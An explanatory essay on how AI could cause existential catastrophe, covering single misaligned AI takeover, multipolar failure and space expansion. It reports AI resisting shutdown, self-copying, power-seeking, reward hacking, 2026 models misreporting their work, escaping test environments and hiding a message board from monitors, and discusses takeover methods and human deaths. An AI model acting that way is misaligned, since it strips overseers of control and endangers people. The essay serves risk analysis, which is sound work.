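# How AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and what each way would mean for the long-term future

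## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and what expansion into space means

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys, or permanently and drastically curtails, the long-term potential of Earth-originating civilisation. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one in several ways. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity would want, could seize control of the world. Many AI systems could escape human control or fight one another. People could gradually lose their influence as machines replace them in the economy and the state, or they could use AI to make weapons that kill everyone. A small group could use AI to rule permanently.

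How bad each of these pathways would be depends partly on what follows the catastrophe over millions or billions of years. Some would leave a powerful AI, which might be able to send machines to other stars and galaxies. Others would leave no intelligent life on Earth, though another intelligent species might evolve there or aliens might one day arrive.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay that compares the definitions in use, Bostrom wrote in 2002 of a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later specified that this meant potential for "desirable future development", so the definition also covers a civilisation that survives and grows but produces nothing worth having.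 In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Philosophers still disagree about the details of the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether it should depend on how things turn out or on the prospects at the time, and whether the relevant loss is of potential or of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability). The second question matters if, for example, a disaster leaves the survivors a one-in-a-million chance of rebuilding a great civilisation. Their potential is arguably intact, since a great future is still possible, but nearly all the expected value is lost.

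Human extinction is the most obvious example of an existential catastrophe, but not the only one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a misaligned superintelligent AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

Extinction can also happen without a catastrophe. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, point out that genetic drift will probably turn our descendants into a different species, and that people may engineer biological or non-biological successors. If this happened slowly, with everyone's consent, and the successors carried civilisation on, humanity's potential could be entirely intact even though no *Homo sapiens* remained. Baum and colleagues therefore count any civilisation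 that traces back to the present human population as human civilisation. Similarly, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord defines "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

The case of an AI that kills everyone and carries on alone is harder to classify. Its civilisation would also trace back to us, so *Beyond Existential Risk* treats human-originating civilisation as surviving an AI revolution even if no human does. On Bostrom's wording, the event is therefore an existential catastrophe only if the AI's future falls drastically short of the one humanity could have had. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate premises. The fifth of his six premises is that AI systems will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and the sixth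 is that this will be an existential catastrophe. A reader could accept the fifth and reject the sixth. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that systems outside human control impose on people, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints that AI might bring about, and each needs its own evidence.

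Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People live in widely scattered places and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to identify what would kill all the survivors too.

In an irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Even a severe collapse can be reversible, and recovery may take centuries. Recovery does not require recreating today's institutions or technologies.

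Permanent human disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. They could still be numerous, healthy and rich. Handing decisions to machines does not amount to permanent disempowerment if people can still change the rules or take the authority back, as they often can when they delegate.

The endpoints can overlap, and they need not follow one another in any order. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate each endpoint from the odds of reaching it: a population with poor prospects of survival is not yet extinct. Their accounting of the odds is simple. Let C be a civilisation-scale disaster that AI brings about, E the arrival at any of the endpoints, and Q the probability of avoiding all of them once C has happened. Then:

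P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers futures in which humanity gradually loses its influence without a disaster. An estimate based only on the chances of a disaster and of recovering from it omits these futures. We also cannot get Q by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint, because they may not be independent.

Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as existential because they assume it would also end the prospects that matter for humanity's future. They accept that anyone who counts successors as part of that future would have to define continuity and revise the classification. Their endpoints cover what happens to people, but the long-term future also depends on what happens to the rest of the region that a civilisation from Earth could have used.

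### The reachable universe

That region is very large but finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates this distance as 16.5 billion light years, based on where the galaxies are now. Astronomers can see much farther, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light now arriving from there set out when those regions were closer to us. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the reachable universe is about (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³, or 4.5 per cent, of the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which matches Ord's figure.

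Within the boundary there are roughly 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, the smallest of which will burn for trillions of years. A civilisation spread over many of these galaxies would be much harder to destroy than one on a single planet. If the value of the future grows with the number of good lives in it, nearly all the value at stake lies outside the solar system. But Baum and colleagues note that population size matters less in theories concerned with the average quality of life, and that some theories place value on humanity's survival and flourishing but not on its numbers.

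How much of the region a civilisation could settle depends on the speed of its spacecraft. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction of the speed of light travels that fraction of the distance light would. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach a tenth of the radius and so only a thousandth of the matter. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, it might never leave the Milky Way.

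The date of departure matters much less than one might expect. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that what counts is the relative loss, which is about one part in five billion a year. His later calculations give the following losses.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
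| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

Ord concludes that delaying expansion by even millions of years is worthwhile if the delay makes success perceptibly more likely or improves what the civilisation does when it arrives. By the same figures, if humans died out and another intelligent species took 100 million years to evolve on Earth, it could still reach about 98 per cent of the galaxies reachable today.

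All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. This ratio is −1 if the density is constant. If *w* were between −1 and −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite, but above −1/3 there would be no limit. If *w* were below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Ord wrote in 2021 that the best estimates of *w* were within about 10 per cent of −1.

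### Whether anyone could get there

The speed of light sets only an upper bound on how far a civilisation could expand, and a civilisation might be unable to get anywhere near that limit. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that it could. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, by showing how many other galaxies aliens could have come from. So they worked out how humanity might settle every galaxy in reach, using only designs compatible with known physics. They also assumed that people will eventually be able to do whatever happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task that can be done.

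The plan begins on Mercury, with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining, so growth is exponential. If each batch of material takes five years to process and half the planet is usable, the machines take Mercury apart in just over 31 years. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the sun that turns a third of the sun's output into usable power.

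The swarm then powers launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, which fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself, and anything else it needs, from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a mass of 30 grams for the replicator, partly by analogy with the acorn, which can weigh a gram and still produce a tree.

Stopping is the difficult part, because the probe has to carry the fuel for it. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed as

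Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

where c is the speed of light, I measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass after. Because of the logarithm, a modest gain in speed can require an enormous gain in fuel. A fusion rocket needs about 13.6 tonnes at the start to stop 30 grams from 80 per cent of light speed. To stop the same 30 grams from 99 per cent it needs more than a billion tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each kind of rocket with a speed it can manage.

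| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes launched | Time at full solar output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

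The fusion plan needs the most energy. Its probes carry a total of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Allowing for losses in the collectors and launchers, launching them takes six hours of the sun's output, the figure in the paper's title. The 30-gram replicator is a bold assumption, so Armstrong and Sandberg repeat the calculation with a 500-tonne replicator, based on a conservative design from 1980. The launches then take between 754 and 11,400 years of the sun's output, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale.

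Their galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast, losing speed as space expands. Because of this expansion, a probe launched at half the speed of light can get only about 4 billion light years. Ord's figure for a craft that maintains its speed is twice that.

Armstrong and Sandberg name two weak points, rocket efficiency and dust. They are especially unsure of the fission rocket, which they assume gets 90 per cent of the theoretical yield from its fuel. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, so they plan for 40 probes per galaxy, expecting one to arrive. They warn that if large grains were ten times as common, even leaving the Local Group would become problematic. Their own formula gives a somewhat better result. With ten times the dust, 40 probes per galaxy would still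 be enough out to about a tenth of the original distance, but the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions each.

There is a good case that expansion into space is feasible, though the farthest galaxies and the shortest timetables rest on optimistic assumptions about engineering. The case is much the same whether humans or AI do the expanding. Ord observes that journeys of millions of years would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans, and the replicators in the 2013 plan run on AI. A human civilisation would probably spread using machines, and an AI that had replaced it could use the same ones.

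### Three questions for every pathway

If expansion is possible, someone may eventually occupy the region that humanity would have settled. The candidates are:

- humans, or successors they have chosen
- a misaligned AI
- another species from Earth
- aliens
- nobody

Which of them a given AI catastrophe leads to depends on the answers to three questions.

Catastrophes differ in who or what survives them. An engineered disease could kill every human and leave no working AI behind, while other life on Earth kept evolving. After an AI takeover, at least the AI would survive. People might too, but their survival would depend on the AI, much as the survival of pandas depends on humans.

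It is disputed whether an AI would want to expand into space. If an AI destroyed humanity but did not expand, it would take over Earth and leave the other galaxies to anyone who could reach them.

A misaligned AI expanding from Earth might end up with only part of the region it could reach, and aliens with the rest, in proportions that depend on who started first and how fast each of them travels. The first to arrive at a star system may be able to keep it indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that an advanced civilisation could hold a system even against an attacker with far more resources, because of the distances involved, the protective dust clouds it could create, and its ability to threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) models meetings between two expanding civilisations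 and finds that almost any plausible sighting of another one means some limit on the observer's own future expansion. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that set out today from anywhere within 33 billion light years could compete with us for some of the same galaxies, even if it was too far away to reach Earth.

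## One misaligned AI takes over

In the best-known account of an AI catastrophe, a single system becomes far more capable than people, pursues goals its makers did not intend and takes control of the world. Bostrom gave this account its classic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to an AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

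The case rests on four claims:

- Training does not settle which goals an AI ends up with.
- Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.
- One AI could gain a lead large enough to defeat every rival.
- Nobody could take control back afterwards.

It is physically possible for machines to far outperform human brains. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's point that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles in that time. Computers can also fill a warehouse, since they don't have to fit inside a skull, and people can copy software but not brains. Speed alone doesn't make a machine more intelligent, but human ability is clearly not the upper limit. An AI with its own aims would also be a different kind of hazard from earlier technology because it could work against the people trying to contain it, whereas fallout from a nuclear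 accident does great harm but doesn't work against the people who clean it up.

### Goals that training does not settle

Developers do not write a modern AI's goals by hand. They train a large network until it scores well on some measure, which is usually a stand-in for what they want. Carlsmith gives several cases in which an AI scored well without doing what its developers wanted. One system, trained to race a boat, earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained with human feedback to grasp an object, learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Faults like these are easy to fix in weak systems, but they become harder to foresee as AI improves, because people value capable AI partly for finding solutions they would never have thought of.

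Even a perfect measure wouldn't guarantee that an AI learned the right goal, because training selects for behaviour, and many goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who care about food, sex and friendship for their own sake, and who use contraception. Similarly, an AI could learn a goal that matched its developers' wishes only in the situations it had met in training.

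A capable AI would presumably understand what its developers wanted but might not pursue it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. Carlsmith points out that if programmers built an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to start trying to win. The thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice, so the argument depends on the gaps in training.

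Testing gives only partial protection. An AI that understood its situation and had long-term goals would have a reason to behave well until people deployed it. If developers penalised it for lying, it might learn to avoid only the lies they could detect.

Developers do not need perfection, though. A cleaning robot doesn't have to share its owner's politics to be safe, and a well-designed AI could shut down or ask for guidance whenever it encountered something unfamiliar. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would never misbehave in any physically possible situation from one that does not misbehave in the situations it actually encounters. Meeting the weaker standard is enough for safety, but it is much harder to predict how difficult that will be.

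### Why almost any goal makes power useful

Many misaligned goals would cause only limited harm. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, during certain storms, supplies only one of them. The other town suffers, but the AI is not trying to gain control of anything else. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or stopped engineers from removing it.

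Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argued that agents with very different goals have reasons to adopt similar means, an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, with few exceptions, an AI can usually achieve more if it keeps running, prevents changes to its goals, improves its own abilities, develops better technology and acquires more resources. It could therefore have reason to do these things even if it didn't hate people or want power for its own sake.

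A simple version of this behaviour has appeared in experiments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with blocks. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, so the hiders learned to seize the ramp first and lock it inside with them. Nobody had rewarded either team for controlling objects. The experiment used a very simple environment, though, and its designers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

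Critics reply that many intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith thinks this has more to do with their circumstances than their nature. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also live among rivals of roughly equal strength, under laws and moral constraints. A superintelligence might have no comparable rival and might not share human morals.

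A better objection is that training could produce AI that never considers seizing power, much as most people never consider murder. Carlsmith takes this seriously but doubts that such training would be easy. Murder seldom serves anyone's aims, so people lose little by ruling it out. A misaligned AI would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help it, yet consistently ignore plans to seize it. He describes this part of the argument as one of the places where abstract reasoning is most likely to mislead.

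### A lead over every rival

An AI that sought power but was only slightly more capable than its competitors would be one contender among many. Bostrom was especially concerned with what he called a unipolar outcome, in which a single agent comes to dominate the world.

The usual route to such a lead is for AI to take over AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. A reader commenting on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated how large the gain could be. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts, so a million minds as able and efficient would use 20 megawatts, which costs roughly $1,000 an hour. The first AI to redesign itself to anything like that standard could pull far ahead of everyone else. The commenter found it harder to accept that such an AI would act as one agent rather than as many competing ones.

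Fast progress does not guarantee a single winner, because several developers could keep pace with one another. Another commenter on the essay expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than six months, but still puts the chance that several groups will be competing at up to 80 per cent. Soares thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily, so any fight over resources would be short.

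Self-improvement also has practical limits. Carlsmith notes that improving an AI takes computing power, data and trial and error, and that physical processes limit how fast some experiments can run. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform whole organisations that have their own AI. OpenAI has quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the rise of machine intelligence, including the potential for AI to improve itself repeatedly, calls for "extreme caution". So at least one leading developer takes the feedback loop seriously, but its concern is not evidence that a single system would get ahead of all the others.

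An AI with a large enough lead would have many ways to take control. It could hack computers, make or steal money, and pay, persuade or blackmail people into working for it. It could manipulate politics or develop new weapons. In an open conflict it would have some unusual advantages, since a biological weapon would not harm it and its enemies might have no obvious target for retaliation. None of these methods is certain to work. Carlsmith expects a world with such AI to have much better defences than today's, some of them run by other AI systems.

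This scenario is distinct because one AI is ahead of all the others. Several AIs could also push humans out of power together, without any one dominating the rest.

### Control that nobody could reverse

Soares argues that even after an AI had taken over, the people who built it could build another superintelligence, which might be a real threat to it. The AI would therefore want to prevent this, either by killing people or by watching them closely enough to stop every attempt.

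An AI that seeks power would want to keep it for the same reasons. If it resists changes to its goals, it would have no reason to reconsider them later. Backup copies would also make it hard to destroy. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Removing it might require shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. People might try to share power with the AI instead, but an AI with long-term goals would still benefit from gaining more, and it would have new opportunities to do so over time.

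If the AI could defeat every rival, probably no one could remove it from power. If its lead were smaller, its control would be much less certain to last. An AI that depended on human workers, or on power stations it could not repair, might seize control and then lose it.

### Where the argument could break

Carlsmith's six premises make it easier to see what has to go wrong. They cover takeover by many AI systems as well as by one and do not assume an intelligence explosion. The table gives his 2021 probability for each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

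| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | AI progress is too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised systems do the work just as well |
| It is much harder to build AI that would not seek power than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | Training removes most power-seeking, or tests expose it |
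| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures prompt an adequate response |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | People contain it |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI creates a future that is valuable anyway |

The probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He calls the figures subjective and unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Splitting an argument into many steps can make the result too low, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true.

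The first premise looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. Carlsmith counts hacking among the tasks that bring power, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model, GPT-6 Astra, that with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If we treat the first two premises as certain and keep his other numbers, the total rises to about 10 per cent. It might rise further. When Carlsmith gave the third premise 40 per cent, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but developers may have far less.

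The fifth premise contains the largest jump, from a trillion-dollar disaster to the permanent loss of human control. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate Carlsmith cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that people can detect and stop. He calls such incidents warning shots, and they could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. Countries have cut back on nuclear power after accidents and avoided human cloning.

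He gives several reasons not to rely on warning shots. Developers might suppress the visible behaviour without correcting the goal behind it. More capable AI would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grew. Some developers might also continue despite the warnings, for profit or because they feared falling behind. Governments still have not solved climate change, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

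### What recent misbehaviour shows

Incidents in 2026 provided some evidence for this part of the argument. In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also reportedly continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

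Other developers have had similar trouble. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported that models had escaped from test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project.

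These incidents support the claim that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle more complex tasks with less help, but it did worse than its predecessor on honesty, so greater ability does not automatically bring better alignment. The evidence for takeover is weaker, since a model may break into a system simply because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Takeover would require both goals that last well beyond one task and the ability to defeat organised opposition.

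So far, developers have also been able to respond. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI deactivated one of the models involved. OpenAI also paused a large training run, which it says it restarted on 28 August after adding new safety and security requirements.

People noticed the misbehaviour in each of these cases, but a test that found none would be harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. It also discusses signs that the model can recognise tests, and cases where models reason about how they will be graded. If a future model passed every test, people would need a way to tell whether it had good goals or had learned what the testers were looking for.

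### Whether everyone would die

An AI could take over the world without killing everyone. In his essay, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone.

Soares gives several reasons a misaligned AI might kill everyone. The first is Yudkowsky's remark that you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also contain energy, and Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that the same area receives from the sun in a day. Even a small head start from burning it could let the AI's probes reach a few more galaxies. If the AI ignored life on Earth, it might still surround the sun with energy collectors, and the planet would freeze. People might also build a rival AI, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them all.

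Soares does not expect trade with a misaligned AI to protect us. Humans keep cows because we cannot yet turn the same materials into something more useful to us. The number of horses fell dramatically when cars replaced them, and those that remain are kept largely because people like them. An AI that could rearrange our atoms into a better worker would not need to bargain with us. We would be safe if the AI cared about us, but Soares believes that getting a highly capable AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

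Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares had left out the numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI by about a month. Ord's figures support this range, since they imply that a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies.

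Keeping people alive would take so few resources that even a faint preference for it could be enough for the AI to do so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano observed that people willingly spend far more on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they do not believe in. The AI might also spare people because others, such as aliens it met later, would reward it for doing so. He thought it very hard to be confident that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

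Even so, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent. He thought indifference a less likely cause than several others. AI systems at war with each other might be unable to accept even a short delay. A fairly weak AI might kill people to win, or to carry out a threat. An AI might also want something else that conflicted with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

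Soares replied that he had only meant to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation rather than keep the people who already existed. Similarly, someone who wanted to protect nature might redesign it to stop wild animals suffering. The two men therefore disagree about what a slight concern for humans would lead a very powerful AI to do.

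Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a fuller estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AI took effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die and the chance of human extinction would be 25 per cent. He considers three causes of death.

**Industrial expansion.** The AI's factories and power plants could boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere as a side effect. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough to save them. Such a motive might fail if the AI was impatient, if rival AI systems were racing, or if the AI never acted on so minor a concern. After allowing for the possibility that the AI has a stronger motive to keep people alive or does not want to expand quickly, he estimates a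 15 per cent chance of extinction from this cause.

Killing people might make it easier for the AI to win or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. If industrial expansion does not wipe humanity out, he expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI that takes over could have strange preferences about them, including a desire to harm or alter them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely and gives it a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

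Together these come to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings expected deaths to about half the population. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the breakdown is more useful than the totals.

A commenter objected that caring slightly about people does not mean devoting a small share of resources to them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. A galaxy contains roughly a hundred billion stars, so an AI that wanted as many stars as possible might not give up even part of one for Earth. Greenblatt accepted that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would behave this way, but he thinks many minds would be different. He argued that most people would not kill everyone on a planet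 to gain one more galaxy, even if they cared a great deal about using resources well.

### What survival would change

Greenblatt does not think that whether people survive a takeover makes much difference to the long-term future. Survivors would still be disempowered, and the AI would decide what happened to nearly everything else. The argument that the AI would spare people relies on this taking few of its resources, so they would probably receive very little. They might keep the Earth, live in a shelter on a ruined planet or continue as digital copies of their minds, but they would not control the rest of the reachable universe, whether or not the AI used it.

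If the value of the future depends mainly on what happens across that whole region, human survival makes up for only a tiny part of the loss. Greenblatt therefore says that lowering the chance of extinction after a takeover from 90 to 10 per cent should probably not change what people do about AI. Soares also cares more about the fate of the universe than about whether a few humans survive in a small part of it.

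Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For them, a takeover that half the population survives is very different from one that nobody survives, and a warning that everyone will almost certainly die would mislead them if it were false.

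## Many AI systems escape human direction or fight one another

A single AI can take over only if it gets far ahead of its rivals. Some researchers doubt that any system will, and expect competing companies and countries to build many powerful AIs at about the same time. People could still lose control of such a world. The systems might all stop obeying people at once, trade with one another until they no longer served any human, or fight one another.

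The odds of a single winner depend partly on what AI speeds up. If only AI research became a hundred times faster, and firms copied one another's ideas no faster than they do now, a developer one year ahead would have the equivalent of a century's lead. If everything became a hundred times faster, including copying, a one-year lead would be as hard to gain as a hundred-year lead is today. The reality will probably fall between these two cases, so faster progress makes a single winner more likely. But developers earn money by selling AI widely, so companies, armies and governments may already depend on many AI systems by the time any one of them could take over.

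### Systems that fail together

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow loss of human influence in its first half and a sudden one in its second. Christiano argues that a catastrophe probably won't involve one powerful AI taking its makers by surprise, though very fast progress would make that more likely.

The sudden version begins in training. A system that sought influence for itself would score well, because scoring well would gain it influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. But developers change systems gradually, and they might get one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to fake it.

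Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful, seeming helpful becomes the best way to gain influence. Only other AI systems could police systems that outthink people, and those AI systems would be subject to the same pressures.

For a while the systems make themselves useful, though occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company steals money, or a law-enforcement system defends itself when officials try to shut it down. People deal with these failures, but if they are good at catching small ones, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the danger.

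In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from behaving well. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave and make the crisis worse. This puts other systems in conditions unlike any in their training, so they fail too, even without a shared plan. Christiano thinks this differs from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them.

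People could also lose control of AI systems without obvious destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it. One reader of the essay complained that people often assume it describes a world without robot armies. The reader said any army worth having would be robotic by that point, so people could not win by force.

Some evidence already suggests that AI systems make the same mistakes at the same time, because many of them are copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 18 of 30 copies working on a computer game independently gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the copies stopped cooperating at the same moment. When copies had to share a queue and could not coordinate, they flooded it with requests.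 In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is closer to Christiano's story. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) set up a hidden message board, shared methods and cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. However, the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring.

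Anderson concludes that something in a shared environment could make many copies of an AI system misbehave at once, even if none of them had a lasting hidden goal. So systems could fail together under weaker conditions than Christiano's account requires. But without lasting goals, they would have less reason to keep power afterwards.

### Companies that stop needing people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes the "production web", a catastrophe that no single person or system causes.

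The scenario begins with a new method that combines language and planning. Technology companies use it to build and sell a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistant can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

Automated firms make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Construction, property, materials and energy companies work with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these companies can run without outside help. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the workers at most of the companies, and the workers have left with generous severance.

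Goods become cheap and plentiful. But each company's software pursues whatever goals its training produced, which is roughly to maximise output in its industry. The companies switch to digital currencies because they find banks too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their payments. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. The courts look for harm to consumers but see none, because people are enjoying low prices.

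By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, none of which the machines need, until people can no longer survive.

Critch also tells a version of the story in which software replaces engineers before managers, and another in which banks automate instead of losing their customers. In the bank version, countries with strict rules have to relax them or decline. Both end the same way as the original because companies still face the same pressure to produce more. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Fixing or shutting down a single AI would not be enough, so he also wants agreements that reduce the competition.

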